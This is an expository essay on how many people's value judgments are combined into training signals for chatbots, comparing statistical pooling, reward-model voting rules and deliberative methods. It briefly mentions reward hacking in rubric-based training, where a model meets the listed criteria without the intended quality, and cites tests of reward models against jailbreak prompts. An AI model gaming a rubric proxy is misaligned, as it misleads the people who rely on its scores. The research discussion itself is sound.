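# Pooling or deliberation: turning many people's value judgments into an AI training signal

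## From many value judgments to one training signal

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build chatbots in two broad steps. They first train a language model to predict text from a very large corpus. Then, in a step called post-training, they adjust the model so that people find its replies helpful and acceptable. Post-training draws on human judgments. Many of these are normative, which means they concern what is good, acceptable or deserved and have no agreed answer key. People often disagree in these judgments, but training needs a definite target, or training signal, which may be a label, a score, a ranking or a written principle.

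Training on many people's judgments therefore requires combining them into one signal. Statistical pooling collects each person's judgment separately and combines the results by a formula, such as the mean or a majority vote. In deliberation, people exchange reasons before anyone records a joint or revised judgment. The same people can produce different answers under the two procedures, and it is hard to tell whether discussion has added something the formula missed or has only changed the answer.

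### Where human judgments enter training

The best-studied route is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes its standard form step by step. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate replies and marks the better one. Developers use many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score. The gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one reply to the other. If 70% of annotators prefer reply A to reply B, A's score should exceed B's by the amount that predicts 70%. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. When they weaken that penalty, a small gap in score can shift a large share of the chatbot's output, so a minor flaw in how the comparisons were combined can become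 conspicuous in the finished chatbot.

Annotators can also give ratings, written critiques or model answers, and users of the finished product give feedback too. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, studied ChatGPT's feedback features as of May 2023: thumbs up or down, a text box, and a question about whether a regenerated reply was better or worse. They drew on a survey of 526 users and concluded that the interface encouraged simple, frequent, individual feedback and discouraged discussion among users. That interface is three years old, but preference data are still in use. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists them among the text used in reinforcement learning.

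Value judgments also enter the training signal through scoring criteria. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but not the quality of an open-ended reply about a medical worry. For open-ended tasks, developers write a rubric, a list of criteria that a reply should meet, and reward the model for meeting them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no verifiable answer. Somebody still has to make value judgments, such as whether a medical reply should lose more points for omitting a warning or for frightening the patient. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that a rubric is also only a proxy, because the model learns to meet the listed criteria, and a reply that meets them may still lack the quality the rubric's writers had in mind.

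Some developers write down general principles in a document often called a constitution. Anthropic describes its constitution for Claude as "a crucial part of our model training process". The company uses it directly in training, including for synthetic data and for ranking responses, according to the Bloomberg report *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, contains hard rules, defaults that users can override, and rubrics for grey areas. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it does not rely on a model's intelligence alone because, although intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, many questions about behaviour have no single moral answer that everyone accepts.

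OpenAI's Model Spec is itself a product of discussion. Dozens of employees have contributed text, anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI reports that real consensus is often possible once people write down the tradeoffs precisely. This is weak evidence that a mixed public would also converge, because it is the company's own account and the participants all work there.

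Somebody has to combine conflicting views whether people are making a comparison that settles one case or choosing a principle that may settle thousands. Halpern and colleagues make this point about constitutions, which they treat as the same aggregation problem at a more general level. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify collective decisions at still more stages, from whether to build a system at all to which training objective to use. They observe that a small number of people currently make many of those choices.

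### Why disagreement forces a choice of procedure

Standard reward modelling treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. This is reasonable when a rater has pressed the wrong button. But research reviewed in *Hidden Consensus* (2026) indicates that disagreement can also come from an ambiguous text, different interpretations of it, or different values. If the values differ, fitting one score to everybody's answers determines how much each person's view counts, even if no one at the company discussed it.

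*Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between the replies of six models, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items. Two people who disagree have no majority, so the experts' "majority" label for about half the dataset depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking convention. The crowdworkers and the experts ranked the six models identically despite differing on many single items, but a reward model learns from the single items, so these disagreements matter more for training one than for ranking models.

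A majority label can also hide how contested a case was. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive speech in HateXplain, a dataset with three annotators per post. Its results suggest that training on majority labels makes models overconfident on the inputs where confidence is least warranted. The paper presents the same effect in reward models only as a hypothesis. It also acknowledges that a 2–1 split might only mean that one annotator misread the post. The votes alone cannot show whether that happened, but a short conversation among the three annotators might.

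In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot to help her persuade her elderly mother to sign over the family house, and the chatbot drafts a warm and effective letter. Six raters score this reply from 0 to 8, where 4 or more counts as acceptable. Their scores are 2, 3, 5, 6, 6 and 7.

The reply is acceptable by a majority vote of four to two. The mean score is about 4.8 and the median is 5.5. A developer who wants to preserve the split can record a soft label, "67% acceptable", instead of a plain yes. Or the developer can have the six raters meet and agree on one score, which might be 6, 3, or some other number.

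### Four procedures

The philosopher David Estlund describes the common core of deliberation as a group publicly sharing opinions, information and arguments on a practical question it faces. The most familiar form is free discussion until the group reaches a verdict, as in a jury room. Two structured methods restrict what people can see of one another. The Delphi method replaces the meeting with a series of questionnaires and gives participants controlled feedback between them. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) reports an early trial. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) describes the nominal group technique, which keeps the meeting but begins with silent writing and ends with a confidential vote.

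| Procedure | What each rater sees | Do raters exchange reasons? | Is the final judgment private? | What the organiser records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical pooling | The case alone | No | Yes | Each person's judgment and the combined figure |
| Free discussion to a verdict | The other members and whatever they choose to say | Yes, without a set order | Usually not; the group gives one answer | Often the verdict alone |
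| Delphi method | Their own earlier rating, the group's median and a selection of unsigned comments | Yes, in writing, through the organiser | Yes | Ratings from each round, with comments |
| Nominal group technique | The ideas that each member reports in turn, and the discussion of them | Yes, mainly to clarify | Yes | The list of ideas and the combined private votes |

Real projects mix these methods. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues, 2024), a guide for medical researchers, includes a final face-to-face meeting among the common modifications of Delphi. The structured methods also use the formula, but only after people have learned something about one another's views. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists a statistical score for the group as one of Delphi's basic features, and the organiser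 of a nominal group adds up the private votes.

If the six raters announce a 6 and the organiser didn't keep their first scores, no one can later tell that two of them found the letter unacceptable, or whether the discussion changed anything. Researchers therefore often collect private judgments first and use their median as a baseline, called the "statistical group". For the six raters, this median is 5.5.

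### Standards for judging a procedure

Accuracy is the obvious standard when a group's judgment can be checked against a correct answer, such as the number of beans in a jar. *Group Judgments* (2005), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares averages, discussion and betting markets mainly on questions of this kind. The letter about the house has no such answer to check against.

A researcher without an answer key can give the same case to several groups and compare their answers. Agreement within one group is a poor substitute because, as Sunstein points out, discussion tends to narrow the spread of opinion and raise confidence even when it does not raise accuracy. He also cites work by the psychologists Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie showing that group judgments vary more than the averages of their members' judgments. Wide disagreement between groups shows that the result depends heavily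 on which group got the case, but close agreement would not prove the groups right, because they might share a bias.

Representativeness depends on whose judgments the signal carries. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, and cites an analysis that found the makers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. Broad recruitment is not enough if the formula then discards some of the judgments collected. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups had identifiable patterns of judging some items unsafe when the majority had labelled them safe. A majority vote discards those judgments, and discussion can lose them too if the people who hold them keep quiet.

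Another criterion is the quality of the raters' reasons, which includes whether they considered the relevant facts and arguments and whether an outsider can inspect their reasoning, which isn't possible from scores alone. Legitimacy is a separate criterion, and concerns whether the people affected have grounds to accept the result. Bachmann and colleagues argue that people who never label anything may still have views about which labels developers use and who supplies them, and that a legitimate dataset has to take those views into account. Sunstein allows that deliberation might be worth having for its legitimating effect even where it doesn't improve the outcome, but adds that participants could hardly take it seriously if they believed this was its only purpose.

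Deliberation also takes time. McMillan and colleagues mention one study that allowed two hours for a nominal group on a single question, and they say that even a two-round Delphi can need 30 days. At two hours per item, the 10,461 comparisons in MultiPref would take about 21,000 hours of meetings. Raters choosing between two short replies would go much faster, but it still seems more feasible for a developer to have people discuss a few dozen principles than every label.

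### Information and drift

Discussion adds information when someone supplies a relevant fact or reason that others lacked. Drift is a change caused by the process itself, whether by who spoke first, a group norm, or the scale on which people had to answer.

Suppose the six raters talk and settle on 3, which makes the letter unacceptable. Perhaps the rater who gave it a 2 had noticed an earlier message, which the others had skimmed, where the user mentions her mother's dementia. The others reread the chat and lower their scores to account for information that the pooled median of 5.5 did not reflect. But the same rater may instead have spoken first and very confidently, without mentioning anything new, and the others, who were never very sure, went along. This drift would produce the same recorded verdict of 3.

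A harder case lies between these. The rater argues that nobody should use a machine's eloquence to get property out of a parent, whether or not the parent has dementia. The others had not thought of this, and they lower their ratings to 3, though no fact about the chat has changed. People will disagree about whether the group learned something or gave in to a moraliser, depending on whether they find the argument good or sanctimonious. Calling the shift an improvement therefore means taking a side on whether the letter was acceptable.

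Sunstein acknowledges that a sceptic about morality would deny that any such shift can be right or wrong. He answers that many different views of morality allow for individual error (his examples are the persistence of slavery and racial segregation), and that if individuals can be wrong, so can groups. The pressures that lead people to withhold what they know on factual questions, chiefly deference to others and fear of their disapproval, also operate on moral questions. This seems right as an argument that groups can err, but it does not help anyone identify which shifts are errors.

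Pooling has the same problem. Sunstein doubts that the average view of a thousand people could settle the morality of capital punishment, because they may share a bias and there is no simple way to test for one. For normative questions, he recommends discussion structured to get people to say what they know, rather than averaging.

Some of this can still be tested. Many normative questions have factual parts that someone can check, such as whether the mother has dementia. Researchers can also keep the case fixed and vary only who speaks first or which scale the raters use. If the verdict changes, that change is drift, whichever verdict is correct. To test whether information moved the group, they can show its arguments in writing to people who never attended the meeting. If these readers' views shift about as far as the group's did, the arguments probably explain the shift. If their views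 don't change, the meeting itself may have caused the group's shift, though the arguments may also be less persuasive on paper.

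## What statistical pooling computes

The table applies four pooling formulas to the six raters' scores for the letter about the family house, and to those of an invented second group in which almost everyone gave a 5.

| Formula | First group (2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 7) | Second group (4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| Median | 5.5 | 5 |
| Majority verdict | Acceptable, 4 to 2 | Acceptable, 6 to 0 |
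| Soft label | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The two means are identical, so a developer who keeps only the mean cannot tell a contested letter from one that everybody finds passable. The mean does reflect how strongly raters feel. If the rater who gave a 2 had given a 0, the mean would fall to 4.5 and the other three figures would not change. The median depends on the order of the scores, so a single rater cannot move it far by exaggerating. Which property is better depends on why a score is extreme. The rater may have seen something serious in the case, or may have learned that extreme scores have more influence.

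The majority verdict treats ratings of 5 and 7 alike. It also depends on the threshold for acceptability. If that were 6 instead of 4, the vote would be three to three. The soft label records the size of the minority, but not who is in it or how strongly they object. It is also imprecise with only six raters. If they are a random sample of the public, 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.19, so the public could easily be evenly split.

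### Shared errors and the number of raters

Averaging reduces error because individual mistakes partly cancel. How far they cancel depends on whether the raters make the same mistakes. Suppose each score equals a target value plus an error. The target might be a correct answer or, for a normative judgment, the average view of the population that the developer wants to represent. The errors average zero, each has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n scores is then nσ² for the individual errors plus n(n − 1)ρσ² for the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

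σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With σ = 2 and ρ = 0.2, the variance is 1.33 for six raters and 0.83 for 100. It never falls below ρσ², which is 0.8 here. If the errors were independent, 100 raters would bring it down to 0.04, and five would already bring it below 0.83. A developer would do better to find raters whose errors are less correlated than to add more raters, since six raters with a correlation of 0.05 also give a variance of 0.83.

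Raters' errors can be correlated because they come from similar backgrounds, follow the same guidelines or use the same labelling interface. If the interface cut off the message about the mother's dementia, everyone would rate the letter too highly, and adding a thousand more raters who used it would not help. The formula does not capture a bias that all recruits share in every case, because it assumes that errors average zero. Averaging scores also does not combine facts that different raters hold separately.

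### Condorcet's jury theorem and competence about values

The classical argument for asking many people a yes-or-no question is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that one of the two answers is correct and that an odd number of people vote independently, each with the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority vote in a group of three or more is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With p = 0.6, the majority is right about 65% of the time among three voters, 75% among 11 and 98% among 101. If p is below one half, the result reverses, and with p = 0.4 the majority among 101 voters is right about 2% of the time.

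Independence matters as much here as it does for the mean. Suppose the interface hides the decisive message in one case out of five. Each rater is right with probability 0.2 in those cases and 0.7 in the others, so the average is still 0.6. With many raters, the majority vote will be right in about 80% of cases and wrong in the rest, and adding more raters won't change that.

The competence condition is harder to apply to values because it presupposes a correct answer. Someone who believes in moral truth can read p as a person's chance of judging correctly, but then needs a reason to think that people are usually right about the question. Sunstein's example of a persistent moral error is slavery, and most voters in many societies would presumably have had a p below one half on that question.

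A developer might instead define the correct answer as the one most of the public would give. Randomly chosen raters are then competent by definition. If 55% of the public finds the letter acceptable, each rater has a 55% chance of giving the "correct" answer. The theorem then becomes a fact about sampling, that the majority in a large sample will probably match the majority of the public. If the standard is a company's written policy, the developer can measure raters' competence with test cases, but a high score does not show that the policy is good.

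A rater's label might also count as right if it matches the rater's own considered view, meaning what this person would say after reading the whole chat and hearing the main arguments. Quick labels may not match that view. If haste pushes most raters toward the same mistake, p falls below one half, and pooling more quick labels makes the mistake nearly certain. Of the options a developer has, I think this reading fits normative judgments best, but it also makes p hardest to measure.

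### The voting rule inside a reward model

A developer who trains a reward model may never discuss voting rules, but the fitting procedure amounts to one. The usual procedure is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the predicted share of annotators who prefer reply y, with score r(y), to reply z, with score r(z), is:

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when annotators differ, the fitted scores rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda score is the average share of annotators who prefer it to a randomly chosen rival.

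Suppose a developer collects three replies to the user who wants her mother's house. Reply A declines to write the letter. Reply B contains the letter and urges her to get her mother to see an independent solicitor. Reply C contains only the letter. Of 100 annotators, 55 rank the replies A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Majority contests won |
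|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 2 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 1 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | 0 |

Bradley–Terry fitting ranks B first. If A's score is set to 0, B's is about 0.53 and C's is about −0.99. These scores imply that 63% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 45% do. One score per reply cannot reproduce all three proportions in the table, so the fit matches each reply's average win rate but gets the pairwise proportions wrong.

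Halpern and colleagues set out the proof. At the best-fitting scores, no small change to any one reply's score improves the fit. This happens when the reply's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate, which is its Borda score. For B, the predicted rates of 63% and 82% have the same average as the observed rates of 45% and 100%. A reply's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the reply with the higher Borda score must also have the higher fitted score.

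The proof assumes that the developer knows the true proportions for every pair and can give each reply any score. A real reward model learns from sparse comparisons and computes all its scores with one network, so improving one score shifts others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward that is a linear function of the replies' features cannot implement Borda. Halpern and colleagues describe cases where such a reward ranks a reply below one that every annotator considers worse. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that reweighting the comparisons can prevent this failure.

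Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. In the example, this turns the 55% preference for A over B into 100%, and A comes first. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this preprocessing implements Copeland's rule, which ranks replies by the number of majority contests they win. A step that looks like data cleaning can therefore change whether the chatbot learns to decline or to help with a caveat.

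Each winner has a reasonable claim. A majority prefers A to either rival, which makes A the Condorcet winner. B is everyone's first or second choice, while 45 annotators put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability, and report the standard criticism that it rewards bland compromises. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a five-person example in which red wins under Borda although three people rank blue first, and calls the result counterintuitive. A Borda win seems less counterintuitive here, where the compromise is B and nearly half the annotators rank the alternative, A, last.

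Xiao and colleagues argue that this conflict is less troubling in practice because each pair usually has only one label, and a single label is already all or nothing. But their guarantee applies to the labels collected, which can misrepresent the annotators' preferences. If a different random annotator labels each pair in the example, A wins both its contests about 30% of the time and B wins both of its own 45% of the time. Otherwise the three labels form a cycle. B is therefore more likely to win than A, even though a majority of annotators prefers A.

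Developers can also change the voting rule by changing the loss function, the formula that penalises wrong predictions during fitting. *Differential Voting* (2026) tests loss functions that approximate Copeland's rule and the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking that conflicts least with the annotators' pairwise preferences. In its experiments, the standard Bradley–Terry loss did not identify Copeland winners in cyclic and nearly tied cases.

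### Duplicates, misreporting and cycles

B's victory in the example depends on C. If nobody had generated C, A would beat B by 55 to 45 under either rule. Adding near-duplicates can also change the winner. Suppose the dataset contains nine almost identical refusals, and the annotators are evenly split between them. Each refusal now has a Borda score of 51% and B has 50.5%, so a refusal wins even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

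This matters in practice because language models often generate many versions of the same answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard fitting is not robust to near-duplicates, and illustrated the problem with descriptions of Paris. They used a language model to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance received the highest average reward at first, but descriptions about art overtook them when the researchers added near-duplicates.

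Procaccia and colleagues' remedy gives less weight to a reply that closely resembles others. It kept the average rewards roughly stable in the Paris case. But somebody must decide how to measure resemblance, and this is difficult because a single sentence about a solicitor may make two otherwise identical letters very different morally. Procaccia and colleagues also caution that their case study does not show how often duplicates cause problems in real datasets.

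Borda scoring also gives annotators a reason to misreport. If the 55 who want a refusal falsely mark C above B, B's score falls to 45%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 55%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses that reward modelling inherits from Borda. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a defence proposed by Kleine Buening and colleagues, which takes the median of separate fits and leaves annotators little to gain from misreporting. This defence would matter most where annotators know how the developer uses their labels and care about the result.

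Sometimes no reply beats every other by majority vote. If a third of the annotators rank the replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent this cycle, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent. One way to handle cycles is a maximal lottery, which picks a reply at random, with probabilities set so that no other reply or mixture of replies beats it by majority margin on average. In this cycle, each reply has a one-third chance. But when 55 annotators prefer A and 45 prefer B, the lottery picks A every time, so it resolves cycles but does not protect an outvoted minority.

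### One score for two camps

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the minority's problem using the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of users each lose one unit of benefit from reading about it and 20% each gain ten. Mentioning the grant raises the average benefit by 1.2 units, but 80% of users would choose an answer that leaves it out.

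Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons do not always identify which reply has the higher average benefit, because the labels omit how much each person cares. Ratings carry some of that information, but they give more influence to people with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues add that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two replies from one that is evenly divided between strong opposing preferences, because both produce a 50–50 split. They report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to recover the different types of preference, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences.

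A developer can also train a model to predict a spread of scores for each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which half the labels recorded which reply was more helpful and half which was more harmless, without telling the model which criterion each label used. In one version of their method, the replies themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness labels alone and 77% with the harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% with the two combined, a drop that revealed the conflict between the two criteria.

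They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 25.1% of cases. A model that predicted a spread of scores, and judged each reply by the low end, did so in 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without the low-end rule, the same model preferred the harmful answer in 32.1% of cases, more often than the ordinary model, so recording disagreement helped only when combined with a rule for using it. The two camps here also corresponded to two sets of instructions, which are probably easier to separate than two moral outlooks.

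Other proposals delay merging the camps' judgments. Halpern and colleagues describe fitting several reward models whose combined choices match the observed proportions, then sampling from them. In the letter example, this might produce a chatbot that declines in 55% of conversations, and a user who was refused could ask again. A formula can also require support from every camp, as the consensus score does in Polis, an online tool for voting on statements.

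### When disagreement is information

These methods assume that disagreement is worth keeping, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu et al., 2025) argues that it is. The paper cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which found disagreement in more than 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. It recommends that developers publish each annotator's labels, as HelpSteer2's developers eventually did after first releasing only the averages of five people's scores. Where a single decision is unavoidable, it suggests following courts, which issue one binding ruling and record the dissents.

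Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, accept that disagreement on subjective tasks can be informative, but object to treating every label as equally valid, because people get tired and misread things on these tasks too. They recommend using the type of task to decide whether to treat disagreement as error. They count disagreement about how often a name appears in a document as error. But disagreement about whether a remark is sexist draws on people's experiences and beliefs, so they say developers should keep it after removing what errors they can through training, short sessions and pilot studies.

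They also warn against using detailed rules to force agreement. They describe a study in which researchers classifying violence on television got high agreement among their coders but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Disagreement is also easy to over-interpret. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysian participants judged AI replies to 107 prompts on locally contested subjects. Three people saw each prompt and could accept any number of its three replies. For 79% of the prompts, at least two replies won a majority, so choosing a single winner would discard a reply that most raters had accepted. *Hidden Consensus* connects this pattern to Malaysia's cultural and historical diversity, but about 80% of prompts would have shown it if participants had accepted replies at random at their overall rate of 65%. The evidence that cultural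 outlooks explain the pattern therefore has to come from the participants' written reasons.

### Majorities on reasons and majorities on verdicts

Keeping reasons creates another problem for pooling. Suppose three new raters agree that the letter is acceptable only if the mother can decide for herself and the letter is honest, but they disagree about whether these conditions hold.

| | Is the mother able to decide? | Is the letter honest? | Is the letter acceptable? |
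|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma, and in 2002 they proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual views, count everyone equally, decide every question by the same rule using only the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

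Developers face this choice when they decide what to ask. The letter passes if they poll raters on each criterion of a rubric and compute the verdict from the results, but it fails if they poll raters on the verdict itself. A constitution built from majority votes on separate principles could likewise require behaviour that most voters would reject.

The difficulty remains with soft labels. If 67% of raters say yes to each of two conditions, the share who say yes to both could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. A developer who keeps each rater's full set of answers can calculate that share, but still has to decide whether to follow the votes on the conditions or the votes on the verdict.

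## What discussion can add in theory, and how it can mislead

Suppose three people start from even odds on a claim, and each sees one piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. The average of their estimates is 70%, but if the pieces of evidence are independent, together they support a higher estimate. Evidence that moves a person from even odds to 70% is 7/3 times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false. Multiplying the ratios for all three pieces gives odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 93%.

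If all three had looked at the same piece of evidence, the correct figure would be 70%. A group that reached 93% through discussion would have counted that evidence three times.

| What the three people saw | Average of their estimates | Correct combined estimate | Estimate if they treat all evidence as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different pieces of evidence | 70% | 93% | 93% |
| Two saw the same piece, one saw another | 70% | 84% | 93% |
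| All saw the same piece | 70% | 70% | 93% |

A researcher who records only the three estimates and the group's answer of 93% cannot tell whether the shift reflects information, as in the top row, or drift, as in the bottom one.

The probability the group should reach also depends on its members' starting probabilities. If all three had begun at 70%, they would have learned nothing from their evidence, and the group should stay at 70%. Sobel (2014), in *On the relationship between individual and group decisions*, gives the general rule. For each possible answer, the group divides each member's probability by the starting probability, then multiplies the ratios together and by the starting probability. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rule requires the members' evidence to be independent, given the true answer.

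### Why a well-informed group can be more extreme than its members

Numerical estimates behave the same way. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, give an example in which three people estimate a quantity that they know is usually close to 0. Their noisy readings are 0, 1 and 2. Each person gives this prior knowledge the weight of four readings, so they divide their own reading by five and estimate 0, 0.2 and 0.4. When they share the readings, they divide the total of 3 by seven, and everyone estimates about 0.43, which is higher than any of the private estimates. Each person had stayed close to 0 because they had little evidence, so averaging their private estimates gives a result closer to 0 than the three readings together justify.

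Sobel asks whether an observer could prove a group irrational by comparing its decision with its members' earlier recommendations. He assumes that the members want the same thing and pool everything they know. If there are no limits on how their evidence can be correlated, the observer can essentially never prove it, because some pattern of evidence would make almost any set of recommendations and decisions rational. In one of his examples, each member sees a single number, 1 or −1, and the group has to guess the product of all the numbers. One number alone doesn't help predict the product, so every member recommends 0, but together they can calculate it.

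Under stricter assumptions, an observer can check the group's ratings against its members' ratings. Suppose the members' evidence is independent and more favourable evidence always leads to a higher rating. If every member rates one letter above another, a rational group cannot rate the second above the first. A developer who sees such reversals has reason to suspect either the discussion or the assumptions. Even under these assumptions, a single group rating outside the range of its members' ratings usually doesn't prove that the discussion went wrong.

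An earlier working paper, *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions* (Sobel, 2006), explains that extreme decisions are likely when a fully informed person would choose one of two opposite actions and a less informed person would hedge. A cautious investor, for example, puts only a little money into a risky asset that looks promising, but may put in much more after several colleagues report independent good news. Similarly, raters who can't tell whether the mother understands what she would be signing may hedge with scores of 4 or 5. If each of them has noticed a different small hint of confusion, the hints together could justify a 1.

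*Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation* (Roux and Sobel, 2015) gives conditions under which rational groups' decisions also vary more than individuals' decisions. In Glaeser and Sunstein's example, the variance of the estimates across many such quantities rises from 0.05 for one person to 0.11 for three people who share their readings, while the variance of the errors falls from 0.20 to 0.14. A group whose ratings are more spread out across cases may therefore be telling the cases apart better.

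### Counting shared evidence as new

These results assume that people know how much their evidence overlaps. Glaeser and Sunstein doubt that people do. They describe "Credulous Bayesians", who update their beliefs sensibly except that they overestimate how independent and honest other people's statements are.

Suppose the three people in the example always get the same reading, including the same error. If that reading is 1, the correct joint estimate is 0.2, the same as for one person. Credulous members treat it as three independent readings and move to 0.43. The variance of their error rises from 0.20 to 0.27, but they believe it has fallen to 0.14. They would do better to ignore the readings and always guess 0, which has an error variance of 0.25. Adding more credulous members makes the group's estimate worse, and with ten the error variance is 0.53.

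Raters who judge a chatbot's replies run some risk of this, because they have all read the same chat and the same guidelines. Glaeser and Sunstein also show that adding people with different sources of error reduces mistakes faster in a credulous group than in a perfectly rational one. If raters are at all credulous, diverse recruitment may therefore matter more when they talk to one another.

Glaeser and Sunstein think credulity explains real political discussions better than learning does. They point to groups in two Colorado towns that moved further toward their own side on subjects such as affirmative action, which the public had already debated for years. This evidence is indirect, because an argument familiar to the public can still be new to someone in one of the groups.

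### How discussion repairs a vote, and how it spoils one

*Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) models people who add up the evidence they hold and vote for the option it favours. Evidence here includes facts, arguments, intuitions and normative considerations, each of which supports one option with a certain strength. In this model, majority voting can make poor use of the group's evidence in several ways.

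Suppose four raters have noticed only that the letter's statements are accurate, which counts +1 toward calling it acceptable. A fifth has noticed the message about dementia, which counts −3. The letter passes by four votes to one, although the two points add up to −2. The vote counts the point about accuracy four times and gives the fifth rater, who has the strongest evidence, the same weight as everyone else.

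Voting can also miss evidence that matters only in combination. One rater may notice that the mother is about to move into a care home, and another that she plans to sell the house to pay for it. Neither fact alone counts strongly against the letter, but together they mean that signing over the house could leave her unable to pay for her care.

Dietrich and Spiekermann model discussion as sharing and absorbing evidence. Each person shares each item they hold with some probability, and anyone who lacks a shared item absorbs it with some probability. No amount of discussion can make the group's majority more reliable than a person who holds all the evidence, and even that person can be wrong because evidence can mislead. With five items of a certain quality, such a person is right about 87% of the time.

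A large group that does not talk will approach this ceiling if each member is very likely to find every item alone. With discussion, members need much less private knowledge. In one calculation, each member has only a 20% chance of finding an item but an 85% chance of absorbing it once somebody shares it, and the group still approaches the ceiling as it grows. In this model, an item that nobody in the group has can come only from adding members, not from discussion.

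Dietrich and Spiekermann then simulated groups of nine people with five items of evidence, apart from one scenario with nine items. Discussion improved the majority's judgment when everybody shared a fair amount and no item was easier to pass on than another. They found four kinds of situation in which it could do harm:

- Each person starts with separate evidence. The vote already gives every item equal weight, and partial sharing upsets that balance.
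- People share very little but absorb almost everything they hear. One or two items reach everyone and dominate the result.
- Some items are much easier to express than others.
- Some items are much easier to take in than others.

In every case the harm came from giving too much weight to the most widely shared information. This can reinforce itself, because someone is more likely to mention an item that many people already know. "Her mother has dementia" takes a few seconds to say, and everyone remembers it. It is harder to convey an impression, gathered from remarks scattered through a long chat, that the mother has wanted to hand over the house for years, but that impression might deserve as much weight.

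Dietrich and Spiekermann recommend discussion in which everybody shares substantially and no item has a built-in advantage, though some people may contribute more than others. They conjecture that such discussion helps in general, and their simulations support this, but they note artificial exceptions. Their main model leaves out irrational influences and deliberate bias in what people share.

People's reasons for speaking also matter. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models a discussion in which only those who disagree with the current majority speak, because only they think there is a mistake to correct. In its example, five of nine pieces of evidence favour the better option. Two of the three members support that option, each holding two points for it and one against. The third member dissents and reveals two more points against it. The other two now each hold three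 points against and two for, so they switch. The group now unanimously supports the worse option, and nobody has a reason to say more.

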